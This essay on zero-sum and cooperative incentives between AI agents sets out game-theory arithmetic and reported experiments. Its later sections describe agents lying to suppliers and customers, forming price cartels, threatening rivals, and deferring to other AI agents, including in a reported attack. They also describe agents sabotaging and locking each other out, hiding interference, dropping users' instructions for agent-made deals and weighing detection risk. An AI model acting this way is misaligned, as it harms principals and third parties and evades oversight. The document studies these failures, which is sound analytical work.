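# Zero-sum and cooperative incentives between AI systems, and their effect on safety

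## What counts as zero-sum, and where can competition come from?

An AI agent is a program, now usually run on a large language model, that carries out tasks such as buying, booking, negotiating or writing code with some independence. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. As companies use more agents, the agents encounter one another in markets, in shared codebases and when they need the same computing power. They may compete for resources, help each other, or help each other at the expense of their principals. Rivalry between agents may come from how developers build them or from the incentives around them. The distinction matters for safety because the two causes call for different remedies. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

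### Games, payoffs and one dilemma

A game in this sense has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of actions, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language-model agents, uses a version with small round numbers. Two agents, A and B, choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or to defect. Defecting means serving oneself at the group's expense. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

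| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. In game theory terms, defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for B, so two agents who care only about their own points will both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

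That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Formally, a combination of actions a* is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative action aᵢ, where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and a*₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by switching. The definition requires only stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, as this one is.

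A zero-sum game is an interaction in which whatever one agent gains, the others lose. Dividing a fixed pot of ten coins counts too, even though the payoffs sum to ten, because subtracting a constant from everybody's payoff changes nobody's choice. The prisoner's dilemma does not count, because its payoffs total 4, 3, 3 or 2 depending on the outcome, so the agents can jointly gain or lose. Games of fully shared interest, in which all players rank the outcomes identically, are the opposite extreme. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) caution in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two agents who both want the same prize have symmetrical goals, but share an interest only if they win or lose the prize as a team. Everything between the extremes is a mixed-motive game. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game, with any number of players, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though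 all do better if all cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, give the example of villagers with free access to a forest, each of whom profits from felling one more tree until the forest degrades.

Pure conflict seems to be rare outside board games and the like. Hammond and colleagues hold that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that games of purely conflicting interests make up only a small part of a standard taxonomy of games. Machine-learning research had nonetheless concentrated on two-player zero-sum games, which are convenient for developers. In these games, unlike in mixed-motive ones, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff against any opponent, so a developer can train a strong player without knowing whom it will face.

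A game can be partly zero-sum. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) describes Kalai and Kalai's result that every two-player game splits uniquely into a team game, where both players always get the same payoff, and a zero-sum game. The team part is half the sum of the two payoffs, and the zero-sum part is half their difference. In the dilemma above, the team part gives each agent 2 if both cooperate, 1.5 if one does and 1 if neither does. The zero-sum part gives both agents 0 when they act alike and moves 1.5 points from a lone cooperator to a lone defector. Defecting therefore lowers an agent's team payoff by 0.5 but raises its zero-sum payoff by 1.5, and this net gain of 1 point creates the dilemma.

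### Disposition, instruction, situation

When two purchasing agents bid each other up for a block of computing time that they could have split, the cause may be their disposition, meaning what a model tends to do across situations as a result of its training. It may be the instruction, meaning the goal and rules that a deployer gives an agent for the task. Or it may be the situation, meaning the payoffs, resources, rules and other agents that an agent faces.

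There is some evidence that each of these matters separately. On disposition, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent across models. On these figures, a company that moved its procurement agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The paper attributes the spread to how each provider fine-tunes its models' behaviour. That is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot show which part of the training caused the spread.

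Instructions to cooperate do not always produce cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that were told to maximise the whole system's revenue and lost nothing by sharing information, yet some still failed to share it. The experimenters tried spelling out a protocol (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready), paying agents for sharing, and hiding what the other agents were earning. Paying for sharing distinguished models that could help but did not from models that were not competent at the task. Hiding the others' earnings improved o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini substantially, which suggests that seeing other agents' revenue had triggered something like competition despite the instruction.

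Competition can also come from the situation. All six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, large and small, with and without reasoning, always defected in one-shot dilemmas. They reached cooperative outcomes much more often when the experimenters added, for instance, enforceable contracts. So differences in disposition that appear in one set-up can disappear in another, and changing the rules can change how models behave without changing their weights (the numbers set during training).

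Observing agents' behaviour seldom shows where their competition comes from. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) makes this argument about cooperation, but it also applies to rivalry. An agent may help another because it values the other's success for its own sake or because helping benefits it, and the help looks the same either way. To distinguish these motives, an experimenter has to create a case where they would lead to different behaviour. One way is to vary whether the other agent will learn of the choice, which should matter only to an agent that hopes for something in return. Another is to make an agent's reward conflict with its copy's. An agent that cares about its group should keep cooperating, while one that helped because copies share its goals should stop.

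Perrault and Wilder tried designs of this sort in a simulated economy where each model instance pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. In one scenario, the model holds 9 credits, its counterpart holds 20, and the model chooses the work both will do. They found that models' reasons for their behaviour differed substantively. They also warn that current models' dispositions in this area are not very stable, since reframing the task or suggesting a new role can change behaviour dramatically. A single experiment therefore may not reveal a fixed character.

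Competition between agents can't be cleanly attributed to either design or environment, because a training environment is both. It supplies the payoffs and opponents that a model adapts to, and a developer chooses how to build it. Hammond and colleagues accordingly list the design of training environments among the ways to shape dispositions. They warn that developers who select systems on performance relative to others may end up with conflict-prone ones, since one agent's loss then becomes another's gain.

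The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the ambiguity, because it becomes zero-sum if each agent is scored by its own points minus the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0 to each agent, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets −3, even though the points in the original table haven't changed. A developer can introduce this scoring rule by using the difference as the training reward, a deployer by telling the model in its prompt to finish ahead of the other agent, and a market or tournament by paying according to the margin of victory. To identify where the competition comes from, we have to choose a moment, most naturally deployment, and ask what someone would have to change at that point to change the behaviour: the model's weights, its instructions, or the rules and payoffs outside it. What the model learnt in training then counts as part of its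 disposition, even though the training environment was once its situation.

### The same dilemma, solved twice

If each agent values its own points plus w times the other's, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. In both cases, the advantage of defecting is 1 − 2w.

| w | Both cooperate | A defects alone (A, B) | Both defect | Gain from defecting |
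|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 0 | 3, −3 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3, 3 | 3, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | −1 |

At w = −1 the game is zero-sum, and the incentive to defect is three times as strong as it is for merely selfish agents (w = 0). At w = 1/2 an agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Above 1/2, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does, and at w = 1 the two agents' interests coincide. When the game is split into a team game and a zero-sum game, w multiplies the team part by 1 + w and the zero-sum part by 1 − w, so the zero-sum part shrinks as w rises towards 1 and is all that remains at w = −1.

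*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies the same formula for general payoffs, though only for weights of zero and above. Suppose T is the lone defector's payoff, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and S is the lone cooperator's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating beats defecting if the weight exceeds (T − R)/(R − S). Against a defector, it does so if the weight exceeds (P − S)/(T − P). With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both fractions equal 1/2, so the example has a single threshold.

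If a lone cooperator gets −1 instead of 0, the threshold for cooperating becomes 1/3 when an agent expects cooperation and 1 when it expects defection, so an agent with w = 1/2 will cooperate only if it expects the other to cooperate. Hashidate shows that in games of this type, where the fear of exploitation outweighs the temptation to exploit, the same payoffs can support both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium. Moderately kind agents may therefore still fail to cooperate because they don't trust each other to do so.

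*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) studies learning agents whose reward includes their partner's payoff. In a stag hunt, two hunters catch the stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone. In this family of games, giving the partner's payoff more weight raises even the agent's own expected payoff once learning has settled. The paper also notes that in more complicated games, an agent that gives weight almost only to its partner's payoff may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair.

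A fine for defecting can also make agents cooperate, even if they remain selfish. If an outside authority fines every defection f points, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − f, while cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − f, while cooperating yields 0. Any fine above 1 therefore makes cooperation dominant, just as a w above 1/2 did, and if the threat works, no fines are ever imposed. However, the authority has to detect defections, and if it catches only half of them, an agent that maximizes its expected payoff will cooperate only when the fine exceeds 2.

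Willis and colleagues propose changing the incentives through a binding agreement, which doesn't require an authority that can impose fines. The agents commit beforehand to give each other a share of their rewards. In this dilemma a share above one third is enough, because a lone defector then keeps less than 2 of its 3 points and would have done better to cooperate. The arithmetic is the same as for w, since an agent that keeps two thirds of its own reward and receives one third of the other's weighs the two at a ratio of 1 to 1/2. The agreement doesn't make the agents care more about each other, but the formula alone can't be used to distinguish its effect from that of a developer building concern for others into the agent.

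With both remedies in place, the gain from defecting is 1 − 2w − f. Suppose a regulator assumes that agents are selfish and sets the fine at 1.5, which includes some safety margin. If competitive training has left the agents with a w below −0.25, they will pay the fine and keep defecting. Anyone who designs the rules therefore needs at least a rough idea of the agents' dispositions.

### What hangs on the answer

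If competition comes from the agents' dispositions, developers could find and change the training that pushes w down, and the conflicts would fade in any setting the agents entered. If it comes from the situation, good agents may still end up in conflict. An agent that is selfish in the sense of w = 0 need not be malicious, since it may be doing its honest best for its own principal without having been asked to look after anyone else's.

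Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, make this precise. In their model, each principal delegates to one agent. They distinguish problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. Solving the control problem does not solve the cooperation problem. In some two-player, two-action games, both agents match their principals' preferences perfectly and respond to each other without error, yet the only Nash equilibrium loses nearly everything. The paper measures this loss as a share of the gap between the principals' welfare if all could get their favourite outcomes at once and their welfare if all got their worst. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the loss is one third (an average of 1 instead of 2, on a scale from 0 to 3). They prove that it can be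 arbitrarily close to 1.

Nobody has to build agents with w = 0. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course text *Mixed Motive Settings* accepts that no law of nature makes AI agents behave like self-interested humans, but argues that developers have clear financial reasons to sell agents that are strategic and hard to exploit.

Suppose an agent with w = 0.6 plays the dilemma against one with w = 0. The first cooperates, because even against a defector it values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.6. Its principal gets 0 points and the other principal gets 3. The losing principal could have got 1 by changing only its own agent. Kindness works as a remedy when both agents have it, whereas a fine applies to every agent it covers, including those whose developers never considered cooperation. Willis and colleagues similarly object that it may not be rational for independent, self-interested parties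 to adopt built-in concern for others. If customers compare agents by points earned, selection pressure (the tendency of agents that score better on some measure to be kept, copied or imitated) also works against the kind agent. These objections are weaker where one developer or one deployer controls all the agents, so the case for working on dispositions is much stronger there. Agents that expect to meet again also have reasons to cooperate that the one-shot game leaves out.

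### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by how far the agents' objectives agree and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. This is a finer distinction than the one used so far, which treats cooperation as desirable and rivalry as the only obstacle to it.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. Both models had the goal of clearing a path, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models. Neither convention is wrong, but the two conflict even when both drivers have the same goal.

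They use "conflict" to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive game in which at least one agent could be better off without making another worse off. This covers war, but also outcomes without the hostility the word normally suggests, such as the 1-and-1 result of the prisoner's dilemma. Their example for common resources is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language models fish from a shared lake, graze a common pasture or limit pollution. Even the most advanced of the fifteen models tested at the time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

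Collusion is unwanted cooperation between agents at the expense of their principals or third parties. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28 per cent in markets with two stations, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. The pattern strongly suggests that the algorithms learnt to keep prices up together, though we cannot tell how from margins alone. For the stations, this is the 2-and-2 cell of a prisoner's dilemma, but the table leaves out the motorists who pay the higher prices.

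Hammond and colleagues deliberately leave one combination out of their scheme, where agents have opposed interests but people want them to cooperate. In a zero-sum game, no agent can gain without an equal loss to the others, so they have nothing to cooperate on. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to generally decrease as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They think conflict and collusion may get worse with capability, because these failures come from a gap between the agents' goals and what people want from the group, and more capable agents are better at achieving their goals.

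## Does training make AI agents competitive or cooperative?

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant or an agent, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The argument that training makes agents competitive rests mainly on post-training. If an agent scores better by misleading or undercutting other agents, training will make it do so more often, even if the developer only wanted a good negotiator, because only the scores determine what training reinforces.

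### What the reward favours

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q. A's expected payoff is then 2pq + 3(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to 1 + 2q − p. A's cooperation lowers its expected payoff by p points, and B's cooperation raises it by 2q.

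In independent learning, each agent adjusts its own behaviour to raise its own reward and treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings. Over a batch of games, A cooperates in some and defects in others. B's choices don't depend on A's, so A earns one point more on average when it defects, and training lowers A's probability of cooperating. The same happens to B. If both start with a probability of 0.9, they earn 1.9 each. If one update takes both to 0.8, A gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from B's, so each now earns 1.8. Defecting still earns one point more than cooperating, so further updates keep lowering both probabilities until both agents almost always defect and earn about 1. Tewolde and colleagues note that researchers have observed this tendency in learning agents since the 1990s.

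Zero-sum self-play trains an agent against copies of itself and rewards it for winning, or for its margin of victory. The method is convenient because the opponent improves along with the agent. If the reward is the margin, A's reward in the dilemma is 3q − 3p. An action that gives both agents an extra point does not change the margin, so the agent is not rewarded for joint gains.

The scoring causes this, not the use of copies. If both copies receive the sum of their points, A's reward is 2 + p + q, and the same procedure raises p.

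| A's reward in training | Formula | Effect of raising p by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own points minus B's | 3q − 3p | −3 |
| Own points | 1 + 2q − p | −1 |
| Own points plus B's | 2 + p + q | +1 |

These are the incentives of an agent that weighs the other's points at −1, 0 and 1, so a developer who chooses a reward is in effect choosing the w of the previous section for the duration of training. This arithmetic covers only the game used in training, not whether the habit carries over to other situations. A chess program never meets a situation where its rivalry could do harm, but a language model uses the same parameters to play games, haggle and write code, so a habit learned in one task could carry over to another.

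### Training as a subordinate

Many companies now run agents in teams, where one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task and hands the parts to subagents. Developers train models as subagents to prepare them for this work. A shared reward favours cooperation, as in the last row of the table, but a subagent seldom has to choose between its own score and another agent's. The run scores well if the subagent carries out the brief another agent gives it. Questioning the brief takes time and, if nearly all briefs in training are sound, almost never improves the score. This training could give a model a habit of obeying other agents and no particular concern for anyone's interests.

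OpenAI apparently thinks something like this happened to its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately joined in an attack on the company Hugging Face. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in causing its agents to defer to one another.

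This is a developer's after-the-fact explanation, reported second-hand, and other explanations are possible. Anderson points out that the agents probably would not have found each other's messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have followed their peers because the peers gave them an excuse. He also considers whether deference is a side effect of subagent training or a general strategy that models learn because it helps them finish tasks. He would find a general strategy more worrying, presumably because a developer could not remove it by changing one part of the training. It would help to know whether other developers' models defer as much, and how those developers train subagents.

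A small piece of evidence comes from another developer, Anthropic. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Opus 4.8, describes an audit in which the non-profit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute examined 346 simulated scenarios for attempts to compromise AI safety measures. On a light reading of the transcripts, they found one clear and seriously concerning case, in which the model was following another AI system's instructions rather than acting on its own initiative. One case can't establish a tendency, but it is the kind of failure to expect from a model that defers too readily.

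Deference is also compatible with rivalry. A subagent that does what its orchestrator asks will undercut a competitor if that is the brief.

Whether agents on the same team compete or cooperate depends heavily on how the developer divides the reward. Anderson considers a scheme that rewards each agent according to its apparent contribution. Agents could then raise their scores by claiming credit for others' work, or by hiding their own work so that no other agent can take it over. His example is automated research in which every agent can see the others' changes to the code. If the total reward is fixed, dividing it is a zero-sum game even when the task is cooperative.

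### The Vending-Bench Arena episode

The best-documented case of training that made a commercial model more ruthless comes from a simulated vending-machine business built by the testing company Andon Labs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs the business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the money it holds at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs also runs an Arena version, in which several models operate competing businesses in one market. Customers nearly always buy from the cheapest machine. The agents can message and trade with each other, and they can use a tool to report a rival's unfair behaviour.

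For the sellers, the Arena is a mixed-motive game. A price war makes them all poorer, but they can all get richer at the customers' expense by agreeing to keep prices high, which is collusion in the sense used here. Only their final ranking is zero-sum. The instructions strongly encourage self-interest. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an unofficial summary of Andon Labs' findings, quotes a prompt telling the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year.

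Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so. It finished with $8,017.59 on average, beating the previous record of $5,478.16 set by Google's Gemini 3. Claude World recounts that it lied to suppliers, withheld refunds from customers and drew all three of its Arena rivals into a price cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, and Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, lied about paying refunds, formed cartels, and used their control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

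Anthropic traced part of this to its own training. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, which try to cheat or manipulate the model. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and left it out of Opus 4.8, released in May 2026.

Opus 4.8 was more honest but much worse at business. Andon Labs found no sign of the earlier deception or the use of supplies as leverage. But Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. In the Arena, it charged much more for a Coke than its competitors did and wouldn't lower the price even when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning" in its reasoning. It lost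 to both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The bad behaviours persisted to some extent after Anthropic dropped the training, although Anderson writes that they "disappeared". Andon Labs saw Opus 4.8 fix prices and divide up markets with rivals, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened agents that broke an agreed price, warning one rival that it "would bleed out first" in a price war. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment within the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethical reasons.

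Anthropic's explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, because Anthropic can see its own training data and says that it monitors how different training environments affect its models' behaviour. The results also fit the explanation, since a model without practice against cheats should be easier to cheat. But Anthropic gives no results from a controlled comparison, which would train only one of two copies of the same model in the business environments and run both against the same opponents. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ in other ways. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 did, and Andon Labs suspects that it lost some of its memory as a result, because it had to condense its history more than twice as often. Opus 4.8 earned much more at a lower setting, though still less than Opus 4.7. So the missing training probably doesn't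 account for the whole fall in performance, and losing track of its business may also have made the agent worse at scheming.

Later models give reason to doubt that Anthropic simply found the cause and removed it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a partial return to the old conduct in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 invented a lower quote from another distributor to push a supplier's price down, and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization". In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable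 5 also sent roughly six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but Andon Labs found that the share of its messages devoted to coordination was also more than twice as high.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, then set a Vending-Bench record while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The Japanese site TechFeed, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the Arena, compared with 2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for the Chinese model Kimi K3. In one case, Opus 5 dropped its agreement with Kimi K3 and hid this for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. Some of these broken promises may have been good for customers, since a truce between sellers keeps prices up. Days earlier, Anthropic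 had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be right if Anthropic's audit contained few situations in which deceiving a competitor is profitable.

Comparing models from different developers gives better evidence that design affects behaviour than comparing successive Claude models. In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Andon Labs found that only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. All three models worked in the same market under the same rules, so the difference must come largely from the models themselves. However, they differed in willingness to collude, which is not the same as competitiveness. The Claude models that competed hardest were also the most inclined to form cartels, and both behaviours raise the bank balance they are prompted to maximise.

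### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Business training is a special case, but nearly all developers now train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train this ability by reinforcement learning, largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, as evidence that this kind of training makes models less cooperative. The reported failings include free-riding, where an agent benefits from others' contributions and contributes nothing itself.

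A public goods game shows why calculation might have this effect. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each of three players can keep one point or contribute it, and each contributed point gives half a point to every player. If all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only half of the point they give up, so a player who works through the numbers will see that keeping it leaves them with more, whatever the others do. A model that answers immediately may contribute because it was trained on a lot of text in which decent people contribute.

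If this is right, the earlier models' cooperation was never very reliable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns against being reassured by agents that cooperate only because they are bad at strategy. It adds that the classic games probably appear in the training data, so a model may be repeating a familiar answer and may behave differently in a messy real negotiation.

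In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues found that models defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning. This doesn't refute the earlier papers on reasoning, because when every model always defects, the experiment can't show that reasoning increases defection. The tasks also differ, since the CoopEval models had instructions to pursue selfish goals and were following them when they defected. Newer models without visible reasoning may also have learned the same habits of calculation from their training. Testing that would require comparing older and newer models on the same prompts, both with and without selfish instructions.

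The models' explanations suggest calculation more than hostility. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models justified most of their decisions at least partly by their own payoffs, including decisions to cooperate once the rules rewarded cooperation. A model's stated reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acted, but the behaviour is consistent with it. If this interpretation is right, reasoning training strengthens the link between payoffs and actions. It would then reduce cooperation in a one-shot dilemma and might increase it in a game where a player loses more than it gains by cheating.

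### Training cooperation in

Training may be able to teach cooperation as well as defection. The simplest method is to include the other agent's payoff in the reward, as in the last row of the table above, but this produces agents that a selfish opponent can exploit. Other work tries to produce agents that reciprocate. The best-known method for this is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent takes into account that its behaviour affects what its opponent learns.

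Suppose that in a simplified repeated game, A watches how often B cooperates and cooperates r times as often, so p = rq, with r between 0 and 1. B's payoff is then 1 + 2rq − q. When r exceeds 1/2, B earns more by cooperating more, even if it cares only about its own points. This is the same threshold as for w, but here the incentive comes from A's reciprocity.

An independent learner in A's position would unlearn this useful habit. It treats B's behaviour as fixed, so A's reward is 1 + 2q − rq and reciprocating less always looks like an improvement. A LOLA learner also takes B's next update into account. If B learns at rate η, its cooperation will move from q to q + η(2r − 1). Each unit of r therefore adds 2η to B's future cooperation, and each unit of B's cooperation is worth 2 − r to A. With q = 0.2, r = 0.5 and η = 0.1, a small increase in r reduces A's immediate reward by 0.2 per unit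 but adds 2 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3 per unit through B's update, so the LOLA learner raises r.

The advantage depends on how far ahead the learner looks. At q = 0.5, A loses 0.5 per unit and still gains only 0.3 from B's next update, so A would have to count the effect on several future updates to keep reciprocating. LOLA does not help in a one-shot dilemma, because B's next step is towards defection whatever A does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learnt to cooperate by reciprocating, while independent learners did not.

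Developers and researchers have more ways to encourage cooperation in language models. Tewolde and colleagues mention prompts that give a model a prosocial persona, as well as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which Piche and colleagues (2025), among others, use to foster cooperation. They object that someone has to choose to apply these methods. A user with no interest in cooperation will leave out the prosocial prompt, and a provider may skip the fine-tuning. They also doubt that such training would keep working under real incentives and as capabilities rise, because further optimisation in a one-shot dilemma pushes models back towards defection.

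The doubt is weaker for reciprocity than for kindness. If B never cooperates, an agent with p = rq never cooperates either and gets 1 point, while an unconditional cooperator gets 0. A developer who keeps training the agent against selfish opponents has less reason to remove reciprocity, because it protects the agent's principal. But ordinary reward-driven training can still erode reciprocity even where it is beneficial in the long run, as the independent learner above shows, because the benefit comes only through the other agent's later behaviour.

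### Why developers train for adversaries

Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 against adversarial agents because agents in the real world will meet people and programs that try to cheat them, not because it wanted the model to be dishonest. Opus 4.8's losses to scammers suggest what a company might lose if a trusting agent did its purchasing. So even if design makes agents competitive, one can argue that the environment shapes the design, since exploitation creates demand for tough agents and developers train what customers need. When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic was already working on new training to improve business ability while keeping the model's behaviour ethical.

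Agents may also need protection outside commerce. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. Anthropic doesn't attribute the lower robustness to the missing adversarial training. If the two are connected, dropping that training made the agent safer for its counterparts but less safe for its principal.

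I think the reply explains the agents' robustness but not their dishonesty. Refusing to pay a fraudulent supplier protects the principal from loss, but lying to a customer about a refund doesn't protect the principal from anyone. Scammers in the environment give a developer a reason to train agents to resist fraud. It takes a reward that counts money alone, however the agent got it, to train them to lie as well, and the developer chooses that reward.

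It is still unclear whether developers can separate the two habits in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists exploitability, trustworthiness, altruism and a preference for ending up ahead of others as distinct properties of an agent, which suggests measuring each one separately. An agent could then score well on both resisting fraud and keeping its promises. GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena without accepting any invitations to fix prices, so refusing to collude doesn't have to mean losing, but this result comes from five runs and concerns only one kind of misconduct. Opus 5's record suggests that the two habits are harder to separate.

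Anderson expects the separation to be difficult. An agent that learns to resist manipulation may hold on to its current goal more tightly, making it harder for its own principal to correct. He also doesn't think developers can solve the problem by adding a second model to penalise bad behaviour during training. As long as cheating is rewarded, the agent is under pressure to cheat in ways the second model misses. Andon Labs's tentative reading of Fable 5 fits this worry. The model was willing to lie in negotiations and collude on prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs suspects that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm the act would do.

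## Do incentives outweigh a model's own tendencies?

If incentives outweigh dispositions, different models should behave alike when they face the same payoffs, and any one model should behave differently when the payoffs change. Andon Labs put different models into one market with one set of rules. The differences it found could shrink or reverse under other rules, so we also need experiments that keep the model the same and change the situation, and preferably some that change both.

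### Three agents, one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the situation fixed and changed the model. In each episode, Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. The idea came from behaviour the company had seen in real use.

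All the models tested soon turned to sabotage. The agents quickly interpreted each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They locked each other out, shut down each other's programs, and hid their interference or made it look like a rival's work.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way out. Episodes in the fourth group never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often apologised in the shared files, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

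In some of Mythos 5's episodes, one agent first won by force, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce, so the 98 per cent doesn't mean that the model fought less. Anthropic notes that its most capable models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict, and that a more capable model can take forceful action sooner.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to measure how well the application performed in each language and keep the best version. The proposals were partly self-serving. An agent whose target language was Rust looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but on which Rust would probably win, and one reasoning trace included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers conceded gracefully, but in doing so they abandoned their users' instructions in favor of a deal that the agents had negotiated among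 themselves.

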